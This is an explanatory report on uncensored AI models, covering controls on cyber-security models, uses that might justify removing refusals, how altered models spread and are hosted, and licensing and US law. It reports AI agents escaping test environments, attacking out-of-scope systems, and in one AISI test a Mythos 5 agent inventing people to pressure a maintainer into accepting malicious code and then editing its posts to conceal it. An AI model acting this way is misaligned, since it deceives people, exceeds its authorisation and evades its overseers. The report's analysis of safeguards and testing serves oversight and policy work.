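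Users of a downloaded model can reproduce isolation better than any other control. Unlike a hosted model, which needs a connection to its provider, a downloaded model can run on a computer with no network connection. This may be safer for studying malware than anything a provider can offer. Isolation can't be used when testing a client's live network, because the model has to be connected to the systems it might damage.

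### Keeping records and reading them

Logs let a reviewer find out what a model did and who told it to do it. They also discourage misuse by people who know the logs will be checked. OpenAI monitors Daybreak accounts and urges users of Codex, its coding agent, to switch on a mode that reviews risky steps before the agent takes them. If a step needs special permissions and could be destructive, the reviewing system can block it, which prevents damage that a log would only record afterwards. Customers can still choose to let the agent act without review.

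The people who have to respond to warnings are often the weak point in a controlled setting. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company missed some warning signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on others. The tests continued even though the records existed and at least one alarm had worked.

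A provider's logs record the user's requests and the model's answers, but not what happens if the user copies an exploit to another computer and runs it there. A real attack is also hard to distinguish from legitimate security work.

Someone who runs a downloaded model can record everything, including commands that a provider would never see. In a company, one team can run the model while another keeps the logs where the first can't alter them. A person working alone can delete entries from their own logs, so others have no reason to trust them, though the logs are still useful for tracing honest mistakes.

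### Limiting what the model may attack

OpenAI has tried to build one of these controls into its model GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying "within the scope that researchers set". A model assigned to attack one server should therefore not attack the server next to it, even if doing so would make the job easier.

OpenAI based its main test of whether a model stays in bounds on the Hugging Face incident. As Riley explains, the test gives the model a difficult task and surrounds it with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

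OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it added safety instructions, but the true rate may not be zero. If a test has 3,000 runs and no violations, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and the model may do worse in situations that look different, such as when a client's network merges into a supplier's without a clear boundary.

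Even so, the reduction is large, and it shows that a model can refuse less without behaving more recklessly. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to carry out attacks that an ordinary model would decline, and it still strayed far less often than its predecessor. Makers of most uncensored models remove refusals without adding training of this kind.

However, the researcher sets the scope, so this training protects against accidents but not against dishonest users. Someone who falsely claims to own a hospital's network could put the whole network in scope, and the model could then attack any part of it without breaking the rules it was trained to follow.

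Software outside the model can set firmer limits. Codex has permission profiles that restrict what an agent can do, and a firewall can block connections to any address that isn't on an approved list. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, unless the agent finds a flaw in the software that enforces them. An honest user can put the same firewall around a downloaded model and get nearly the full benefit, but nothing prevents a dishonest user from leaving it off.

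### Taking access away

Withdrawing access limits how long misuse can continue. A provider can also withdraw only some of it. For example, OpenAI's members who don't set up a hardware key keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to the standard level of model access. This penalty is proportionate because they have probably just been slow to buy a key.

A provider has to notice misuse before it can revoke access, and it can't take back what the user already has. An exploit that GPT-6 Cyber wrote will still work after OpenAI closes the user's account, until somebody fixes the flaw. The threat of losing access therefore deters people who need the model for their job much more than a criminal who needs it once.

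The same power can hurt defenders. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it cut off every user, including those who had done nothing wrong. A suspension like that could leave a hospital's security team without its main tool in the middle of an attack.

Nobody can cut off a team's access to a model it has downloaded, which is an advantage in an emergency. But the ability to cut off access is also the one control that such a team can't reproduce. A company can remove an employee's login from its own server, but if the employee has copied the model's weights, they can still run it at home.

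### Who is left out, and who decides

O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive contracts and compliance work. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks already use GPT-6 Cyber. Much of the software they depend on comes from volunteers and small open-source projects, which have no budget for either and will still face attackers with similar tools. In the screening example, some of the 495 rejected applicants would probably be people like these, who do genuine work but have no employer to vouch for them.

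OpenAI has partly addressed this. Individuals can apply to Daybreak, and in November the company gave more individual researchers early access to Astra under Daybreak Blue. In February it set aside $10 million in model credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI also invites security companies to build its Cyber models into their products, which small firms could then buy. Small projects also benefit when a large company finds and reports a flaw in shared software.

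These answers work better for Blue than for Red. A volunteer who receives a report still has to understand the flaw and fix it, perhaps along with dozens of others, and may want the same model to check the result. The first users of GPT-6 Cyber were a small group of approved customers. O'Shei agrees that their head start is welcome but argues that it is only temporary. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber could become available for anyone to download sometime between March and June 2027.

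Another objection is that private companies shouldn't decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that decision, since Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of a push to sell security products to businesses. A rejected firm might compete with an accepted one. The engineer who complained about giving Anthropic an identity document with no guarantee of approval had a milder version of the same worry.

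The usual reply is that somebody has to decide, and that the company running the model can see misuse and act on it faster than a regulator could. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects can also apply to Anthropic or Google, though that helps less if all three look for the same signs of respectability, such as a well-known employer. Published criteria and an independent appeal would answer more of the objection, but they would slow the process down, and criminals could learn from the criteria what a convincing application looks like.

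## Which other uses justify a model without refusals

Security professionals aren't the only people who want a model that doesn't refuse. Government testers, police officers and doctors have their own reasons, and so do novelists and people who just want a private conversation. A use justifies an uncensored model if it meets four conditions:

- Refusals stop people from doing real work.
- Nothing narrower would solve the problem, such as rewording the request, trusted access or a model trained for the task.
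- The person running the model can judge whether its output is right and stop it from doing damage.
- People who have no part in the work bear little of the risk.

These conditions are matters of degree, and a very valuable use might justify some risk to outsiders. Routine security work often fails the condition that no narrower remedy would suffice, because a model trained for the work does it better than one that has only had its refusals removed. A use that meets all four conditions justifies giving the model to the people who do that work, but does not by itself justify letting anyone download it.

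### Testing what a model can do

People who test models for dangerous abilities have the clearest need for a model without refusals, because they can learn almost nothing from a refusal about what a model could do. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model scored zero on biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge.

Companies use such tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, early results were strong enough that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for hacking, so it increased its testing of the model's safeguards. If refusals had kept the scores low, OpenAI might have protected the model less.

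AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the hardest hacking test the UK institute has run. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It gave them no guidance beyond the goal of recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems.

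*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run cost $168 and took about 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and about 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

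A mistake in the router's settings made the task easier than AISI had intended. The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, but the mistake let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach the protected servers directly. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models could do inside a network than of whether they could get in.

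The network also had no staff or AI system responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. But Zorz notes that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results. The test didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Testers don't always need an uncensored model for this. AISI could ask the developers to switch off their outside filters, which is a narrower step than removing trained refusals and easier to reverse. But that isn't always enough. With its filters off, Sol still refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced security requests, so a tester would need a helpful-only version to find out how well Sol could do that work.

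Helpful-only models also let researchers see what safety training changes, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments with bad advice. The developer of an open-weight model should test a version without refusals because outsiders will soon make one. These uses don't require publishing a helpful-only model, so the developer can keep it on its own servers and delete it afterwards.

### When a test reaches outsiders

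Of these uses, capability testing comes closest to being ruled out by its risk to outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models, after giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, many of them aimed at real people and organisations.

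In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. However, AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

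Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. That share, about a fifth, isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

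Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which explains that the testers hadn't banned tricks such as deceiving people partly because the models "were not helpful-only variants". The models still had their trained refusals, and the testers had expected that training to prevent such tricks. Someone testing a helpful-only model has even less reason to rely on its training and needs stricter outside limits.

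AISI thinks clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that a better prompt might have avoided that particular deception. But a list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged that the private testing firm Irregular had also recently reported models going beyond the limits of their tests.

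AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October it had resumed most of its work, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Both changes limit what an agent can do regardless of its training, so they would also work with a helpful-only model.

Simulation is safer still. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer. With its filters off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This method works well for finding out what a model will try, but less well for measuring skill, because an attack that works on a simulated server might fail on a real one.

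Capability testing still meets the conditions when the testers control the network as tightly as AISI now does. The case is much weaker for an amateur who tests an uncensored agent on a home computer with an open internet connection.

### Examples for content moderation

A filter that blocks harmful text learns from examples, but real examples can be rare or too private to share. A model without refusals can write thousands of synthetic ones. Amazon reduced its model's help with radiological attack plans partly by training on examples of misuse.

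Researchers have used ordinary models to write harmful requests for tests of whether chatbots comply with them. But a filter that checks a chatbot's answers needs examples of harmful answers, and ordinary models more often refuse to write those.

A moderation team can usually judge hate speech or a scam message by reading it. Answers about weapons are harder to judge and more dangerous to store, but the team can train a filter on text that only resembles a dangerous answer, so it could introduce errors on purpose. A large AI developer can generate all these examples with its own helpful-only model. A small forum without one has a better case for running an altered model, as long as it keeps the output private.

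Invented examples may not look much like real abuse, though. Offenders use slang and codes that a model may not reproduce, and a filter trained only on the model's writing could miss them. An uncensored model's examples can supplement real ones but are a poor replacement for them.

### Simulating attacks for the police

Samuel Hunter has suggested simulating terrorist attacks with altered models, but NPR doesn't report that any police force has done so. In the nearest documented example, NCITE compared two models and only the altered one would plan an attack, so refusals can block this work.

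It is less clear that the police need an uncensored model. They can study past attacks, consult their own specialists or ask a provider for trusted access. AI barely improved most of the novices' plans in Amazon's trial, so a bomb-disposal expert might learn even less from such a model. It might still help by quickly producing many variations, including a few the experts hadn't considered.

Those experts would have to check every plan, because a convincing but impossible one could lead the police to guard the wrong entrance. A plan is only text, so a computer with no network connection contains it well, but a realistic plan for attacking a named building would be dangerous if it leaked.

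Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, was alarmed by how easily people could obtain the models that NCITE demonstrated. His concern is compatible with Hunter's view, because the police could use a model that nobody else can download. Such use is defensible for a specialist unit, but its value is still unproven.

### Authorised testing for child abuse material

A company that tests whether its model can produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if the model does so. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that UK law prevented companies from running such tests or put them at serious legal risk. They couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. The law hindered this testing at least as much as the models' refusals did.

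Parliament addressed this in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since 29 June 2026, section 111 has allowed the government to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Parliament has to approve the regulations, and the government has to authorise the tester. A company that starts testing before then can't rely on the new defence.

The government plans to use the power to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online, according to its announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and let the government suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, an option the Home Office wanted because an authorised tester might ignore the safety rules.

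The defence can cover text as well as images. The Act's list of offences includes possessing a "paedophile manual", an item containing advice or guidance on sexually abusing children. A chatbot could write such advice, so a company that tests for it may need authorisation too.

The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a model adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the Act (2026), it is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not at AI developers in general. A chatbot would not be illegal under this offence merely because it doesn't refuse requests.

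Authorised testing is close to an ideal controlled setting because it has a named tester, a stated purpose and a penalty for breaking the rules. Checking the training data for abuse images is useful but narrower, since it doesn't show what the finished model can produce. The tester should often start with the ordinary model to see whether its safeguards work. Testing a version without refusals becomes necessary when others could easily remove the refusals themselves, as with an open-weight model.

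The outsiders here are children, and the factsheet mentions a web page linking to models that offenders had adapted to imitate 128 named victims of abuse. Some people may feel that nobody should generate such material for any reason. The government argues that developers can't fix a model without testing it, and that offenders will run the same test themselves. That is a good argument for tightly supervised tests that produce as little material as possible.

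### Medicine, forensics and military use

Doctors' questions about overdoses and forensic scientists' questions about poisons and injuries can sound like requests from someone planning harm. The problem is best documented in digital forensics (the examination of computers for evidence), which was part of the routine work that Fable 5's filters interrupted for Rob T. Lee. But Anthropic could relax those filters without changing the model's trained refusals.

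There is less evidence that medicine needs a model without refusals. A doctor can usually explain the clinical situation, and a provider could offer hospitals a version that answers questions about doses and poisons. Accuracy also matters more than willingness to answer. A model whose refusals were clumsily removed could give a plausible but wrong dose, and a doctor in a hurry may not notice the error.

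Hospitals and police laboratories have good reason to run models on their own computers, because they handle patients' records and evidence. But an ordinary open-weight model run this way keeps the data just as private as an uncensored one. A laboratory has a case for removing refusals only if it has tried an ordinary model and found that the model refuses necessary work. The laboratory should then check the altered model's answers against cases it has already solved.

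Military planners need to discuss weapons and attacks, which ordinary models often refuse to do. There is little public evidence that armed forces use altered models, though Halloran works for a defence contractor, so at least one company in the industry is studying them. A government could instead pay a provider to train a model that helps with military work but still refuses unrelated requests.

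The condition about outsiders is hard to apply to war, where planners may intend to harm people who had no say in the decision. The main limits there have to come from a commander's duties under the laws of war. People disagree about whether a company should be able to impose further limits. Some say an elected government should decide what its forces may lawfully do. Others say a model works faster than people can check it, so a refusal could catch an unlawful order that a hurried officer misses. Campbell and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt that refusals would catch such orders, since models in a student contest often misjudged which work was authorised.

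### Fiction and adult role-play

Most people who want uncensored models for fiction or role-play aren't specialists and don't need to be. A novelist can judge whether a murder scene works, and the scene doesn't have to be technically accurate. If the characters are invented adults and the text stays private, strangers face almost no risk.

Demand for erotic role-play seems large. Most of the websites that Lin and colleagues linked to uncensored models offered it. Sokhansanj included "roleplay" among the search terms for finding altered models for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. NPR found several people on the social network X who said they used altered models to make pornography.

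A narrower remedy weakens writers' case for removing all refusals. A model could write explicit scenes about adults and still refuse sexual content about children or real people, and it could describe a bomb in a thriller without explaining how to build one. Writers may fairly object that any fixed rule will block some serious novels and memoirs about child abuse, but a model that can distinguish a survivor's story from sexual material would meet most of that need.

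Role-play services carry more risk than a novelist working alone. Some users of one service evaded its ban on prompts involving child sexual abuse. A chatbot that plays a character for months can also encourage a lonely user's worst ideas, as alleged in complaints against Character.AI. Adult role-play justifies fewer refusals about sex, but it doesn't justify removing a model's response to someone considering suicide.

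### Politically censored subjects

Some refusals, such as a refusal to write a poem in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty, protect a government rather than the public. Students and journalists need answers on such subjects, and a poem poses little risk to others.

People outside China can often use a model from another country instead. Someone whose government blocks foreign chatbots may not have that option, and a downloaded model works offline. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on a Chinese model-sharing site, so the people who most need these models may find them hardest to get. They also run the greatest risk if someone finds the model on their computer.

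Removing refusals may not give users an honest answer. If a model learned an official version of history in training, it can repeat that version without refusing anything, and a reader with no other source may be unable to notice. Further training on political questions would address both the refusals and the official version, and could leave refusals about weapons or fraud in place.

### Private general chat

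Many people would like to discuss sex, drugs, illness or an old crime without a company keeping a record. Most of that privacy comes from running the model on their own computer, which they can also do with an open-weight model that still has its refusals. The remaining complaint is that such models refuse too much, for example by lecturing someone who asks a harmless question about a recreational drug. Better training would help with that, as it has in security work with Anthropic's newer models.

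The condition that users can judge the output is harder to meet in private chat than in fiction. Someone who asks about mixing two drugs may act on the answer with no way of checking it. Someone in a mental-health crisis may be the person least able to tell good advice from bad. General chat also covers every subject, so a model that suits it has to answer everything from tax questions to requests for malware. Private chat is a good reason for home use and less preachy models, but a weak reason for removing every refusal.

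### The case for free availability

Some advocates would reject the test because it requires people to justify what they do with their own computers. They would say that anyone who wants to restrict a tool has to justify the restriction. Eric Hartford argued in his essay that the owner of a computer should decide what it does. A model on a private machine does look more like a possession and less like a service than a chatbot on a company's server does.

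This argument from personal autonomy is strongest where the consequences fall on the user. An adult who reads a violent story or a rude joke harms nobody else. Even a risky question about drugs is arguably the user's own business, as long as they understand the risk.

Advocates also point out that people disagree about what is harmful. The developer of software that removes refusals complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". A handful of companies, mostly in two countries, make choices about sex, religion and politics that affect more than a billion users. Limiting models without refusals to vetted specialists doesn't solve this, because a poet in Cairo or Manila can't show a professional need for one.

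The same developer also worries that restrictions would entrench the powerful. A government with an unrestricted model could use it against critics who have only restricted ones. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already decide which defenders get their least restricted models. People also have historical reasons to distrust officials who claim that only they can handle dangerous knowledge.

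But access to refused answers is only a small part of that power. Governments and large companies also have more computers, more staff and the strongest closed models, and they would keep these even if everyone else could download an uncensored model. An ordinary open-weight model already gives a small newspaper or opposition party most of the help it needs with research, translation and writing. The argument about power therefore supports open weights more strongly than it supports removing refusals. It does support removing refusals that protect the powerful, such as refusals to discuss censored history.

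The main reply to all three arguments is that strangers bear part of the risk. When someone uses an uncensored model to defraud a pensioner, their exercise of autonomy harms a person who never agreed to it. Suppose a million people each get $10 of enjoyment a year from an uncensored model that also makes one extra crime possible. The total benefit of $10 million easily outweighs a $10,000 fraud, but few people would accept it in exchange for a poisoning that kills 50.

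Advocates answer that society accepts such risks from cars, kitchen knives and encrypted messages, and that criminals have other sources of help. This argument is fair for ordinary fraud, where uncensored models may add little risk, but much weaker for weapons that could kill many people. The disagreement is partly about values, but better evidence on how much risk these models add would settle some of it.

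### Limits on some subjects only

Most of these uses need a model to stop refusing in one area. They don't need one that answers everything.

| Use | What the model has to answer | What it can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and adult role-play | Violent scenes, and sexual ones between invented adults | Sexual content about children or real people, working instructions for weapons |
| Politically censored subjects | Criticism of governments, banned history | Almost everything that ordinary models refuse |
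| Private general chat | Frank questions about sex, drugs and illness | Help with hurting oneself or others |
| Medicine and forensics | Questions about doses, poisons and injuries | Fraud, malware, weapons that could kill many people |
| Content moderation | Requests for examples of the abuse in question | Everything outside that subject |
| Police simulation | Requests to plan the kind of attack under study | Fraud, sexual abuse material, biological weapons |
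| Capability testing | Whatever the tester wants to measure | Subjects outside the test |

Isaac and Gervais offer some evidence that developers can build such models. Their training on security tasks ended refusals of that work with little additional effect on other refusals. But nobody knows whether training a model to write explicit fiction would leave its other refusals equally intact. A developer would have to test each version, especially on requests that present something dangerous as part of a story.

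Developers can also filter material about biological weapons out of the training data. A model trained this way could freely answer questions about politics and sex and still be of little use to someone making a pathogen, even if somebody removed its refusals.

Filtering out biology that could help an attacker may also remove some that a vaccine researcher needs. Filtering does little about abusive writing or a model's encouraging tone towards someone planning violence, so those risks would still need trained refusals.

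Somebody still has to choose the limits, as an advocate of free availability could point out, but people who disagree about erotic fiction or Taiwan may agree about nerve gas and the sexual abuse of children. A short list of limits that most societies share leaves far more room for different values than one company's full set of rules. Capability testers would still need versions without those limits, because they have to find out whether the limits hide a dangerous ability.

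## How uncensored models spread, and whether they can be confined to specialists

A rule about who may use uncensored models has to take effect somewhere between the company that publishes a model and the person who runs it. Several people usually handle an open-weight model in between. After the company releases the weights, someone alters them to remove the refusals. Someone else compresses the altered version to fit on an ordinary computer, others copy the files to more sites, and programmers build them into applications.

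An uncensored version of a new model can be on sale within weeks of the model's release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by the end of that month Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, was selling access to an altered version. "Abliteration" is a technical term for removing a model's refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

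Anthropic also altered a copy of GLM-5.3. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that the original scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The altered copy scored between 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability.

### Altering, compressing and copying

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) traced this supply chain from January 2024 to early March 2026. It searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise missing safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies.

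That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are unevenly spread. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that account, the overall average is about 1.9.

People who alter models usually leave the compressing to others. At least 1,055 accounts published altered models. Most published only one, and only 24% also published compressed copies. Compression is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three takes requests from the public and converts models semi-automatically. Another has converted more than 26,000 models, few of them uncensored.

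Altering a model also became easier in November 2025, when someone released software that automates the work. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Applications followed a different pattern. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of that growth came before the new software, while compressed models were getting easier to install. This suggests that convenience matters more to programmers than a choice of thousands of models, though two trends over such a short period can't prove it.

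General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. A language model classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. No human checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. The definition of "malicious" included any application designed for hacking, which could cover a penetration tester's tools. "Ambiguous" meant only that an application could have both legitimate and harmful uses.

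A published application may also go unused. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, or an average of about seven each.

The hacking tools that 10a Labs examined used existing uncensored models. The toolmakers had added instructions and connections to other software without altering the models further. A novelist and a criminal may therefore download the same file, and a host that looks only at the file can't tell which of them will misuse it.

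### What 43 million downloads can show

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj studied 8,608 collections of model files and counted 43.1 million downloads of them up to 9 September 2025. One popular unaltered model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

One person can account for many downloads. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time, and many enthusiasts try one model after another. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, so the number of users is uncertain. If each user accounted for 20 downloads, there would be about two million users, but at 200 downloads each there would be only about 215,000.

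Other gaps in the data make the total too low. Hugging Face had no figures for 837 of the 8,608 collections, and it can't count copies that people share elsewhere. A single download can supply a website with thousands of visitors. The 43 million figure is good evidence that these models circulate widely, but it doesn't measure how many people use them, let alone how many use them to do harm.

### Companies that sell access openly

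Abliteration operates under its own name, unlike the sellers on criminal forums. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers: people who test AI systems and computer security, content moderators, makers of training data, researchers, and defence and government teams. Some of these, such as moderation teams, plausibly need a model that doesn't refuse.

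An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and they can't produce images or video. Customers can add their own rules. The company's software can allow, refuse or rewrite each request, remove private details from it, or refer it for a decision. A hospital, for example, could have patients' details masked before a request reaches the model.

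These controls help an honest employer supervise staff, but they do little to stop a dishonest customer, who can choose permissive rules. Abliteration also advertises that it stores no requests by default. That protects a client's confidential code, but it leaves less evidence if a customer commits a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, vet people before giving them access to their less restricted models.

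Critics object to the business itself. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the company's latest model a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of similar sellers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was alarmed that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), from the German technology news site heise online, is more balanced, describing the company's work as helpful to security teams but also as a new source of misuse.

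Abliteration saves its customers the work of altering GLM-5.3 and the cost of the hardware, which is considerable for a large model. The company could reply that anyone can download the model and alter it themselves. Its service probably adds little for a skilled criminal group but more for someone with a credit card and no technical knowledge.

A company like this can still close an account, as long as it keeps the altered weights private. 10a Labs describes another company that commissioned an uncensored model from a hobbyist developer. Other people then published 73 compressed copies of the model, which the company cannot control.

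### Takedowns by the host

Hugging Face has rules that could cover some uncensored models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies, explains in its analysis *Hugging Face Content Policy* that the company can remove content and suspend accounts. Uploaders also have to reduce the risk that others will use their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The wording ConductAtlas quotes bans content designed to damage or break into computers and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can also act on other risks case by case.

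A model that has lost its refusals isn't necessarily designed for harmful use, so the uploader's description matters a great deal. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the site still hosted other unrestricted models from the same uploader, as well as some that other people had advertised for attacks, including one from a group that claimed it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

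The site's record on image models is no better. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would digitally undress a woman in response to a plain request.

Stricter enforcement would probably reduce casual use. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts supplied almost 86% of the downloads, so a host could target most downloads by acting against a few accounts. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from mass distribution. Takedowns would mostly stop people who won't search very hard. A refusal could matter most to those among them who may be acting on impulse.

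Removing the largest copying accounts from Hugging Face would not make the models disappear. If the site had removed the three largest in March 2026, it would have deleted about 4,200 compressed copies and left about 3,960, still more than one for each original. One of the three accounts has since gone from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available in case hosts take altered models down.

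Takedowns also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Novelists would lose models they use for fiction, and researchers would lose the samples they need to study the problem. If Hugging Face closed the account with more than 26,000 conversions, it would mostly remove ordinary models. A ban on advertising models for attacks would harm legitimate users less, but uploaders could get around it by changing their models' descriptions.

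### Downloads for approved users only

A host could instead keep uncensored models available but let only approved specialists download them. One of the altered GLM-5.3 models on Hugging Face already requires users to accept conditions before downloading it. A stricter host might also require proof of identity and employment, as trusted access schemes do.

If every approved user has a complete copy of the model, any of them could leak it. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, through carelessness, theft or malice. With 50 users, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5%. With 1,000 users it is about 63%, and after one leak anyone might obtain the model. The risk is smaller when a provider keeps the weights on its own servers, because a dishonest user can leak only the model's answers.

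Restricting access to ordinary models is difficult too. Some developers require people to log in before they download a model, but Sokhansanj notes that third parties who republish models don't necessarily ask for the same credentials, so people can avoid having their downloads tracked.

Controlled downloads could still work for a small group, such as a few government laboratories, especially if the model never appeared anywhere else. If a model is already public, the checks would inconvenience people willing to go through them and have little effect on anyone else. Independent researchers would have the most trouble proving they qualify.

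### Licences

Developers can also set conditions on how their weights are used. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that they list forbidden uses and make the bans binding through a licence or terms of service. Enforcement was still uneven.

Licences work best against businesses. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which imposes commercial obligations on companies that sell the model as a service. A licence could similarly forbid selling a version without refusals, and a company that can be found and sued would have to take that seriously. A fraudster already risking prison has little reason to fear a claim for breach of contract, and the developer may never identify them.

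A licence that banned removing refusals for any purpose would block more legitimate work. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals to measure the safety gap, and their research would have breached such a licence unless the licence exempted safety testing. Writers and security teams would need exemptions as well. New conditions also wouldn't normally bind people who obtained older models under permissive licences.

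### Current law in the United States

According to Wright, US federal law didn't require developers to build particular safeguards into their models as of September 2026. In August the Trump administration introduced a voluntary scheme for the largest developers to submit new models for a government check before release, but open-source models are exempt. On 29 September technology leaders signed a White House document in which they agreed to "self-police". The president reportedly called the document "morally binding". California's 2025 frontier AI law imposes duties on large developers, such as publishing their safety plans, but it targets companies that train the most powerful models rather than people who alter them.

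Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever software the criminal uses. The gap in the law concerns people who make or share an uncensored model without taking part in a crime.

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

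- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A power to block open-weight models is most useful before the weights are released. Afterwards, a government could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but this wouldn't delete the copies already made. The liability in the SAFE AI Act may not help much either, since a fraud committed with an altered model is what its user intended. All three proposals focus on powerful new models, whereas 10a Labs found that 41% of uncensored models had between three and eight billion parameters.

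Requiring approval before release would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Large companies could afford the evaluations more easily than a university or a small laboratory.

A ban on Chinese models would be even blunter. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering banning their domestic use. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia responded with an open letter, which Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed. He argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models.

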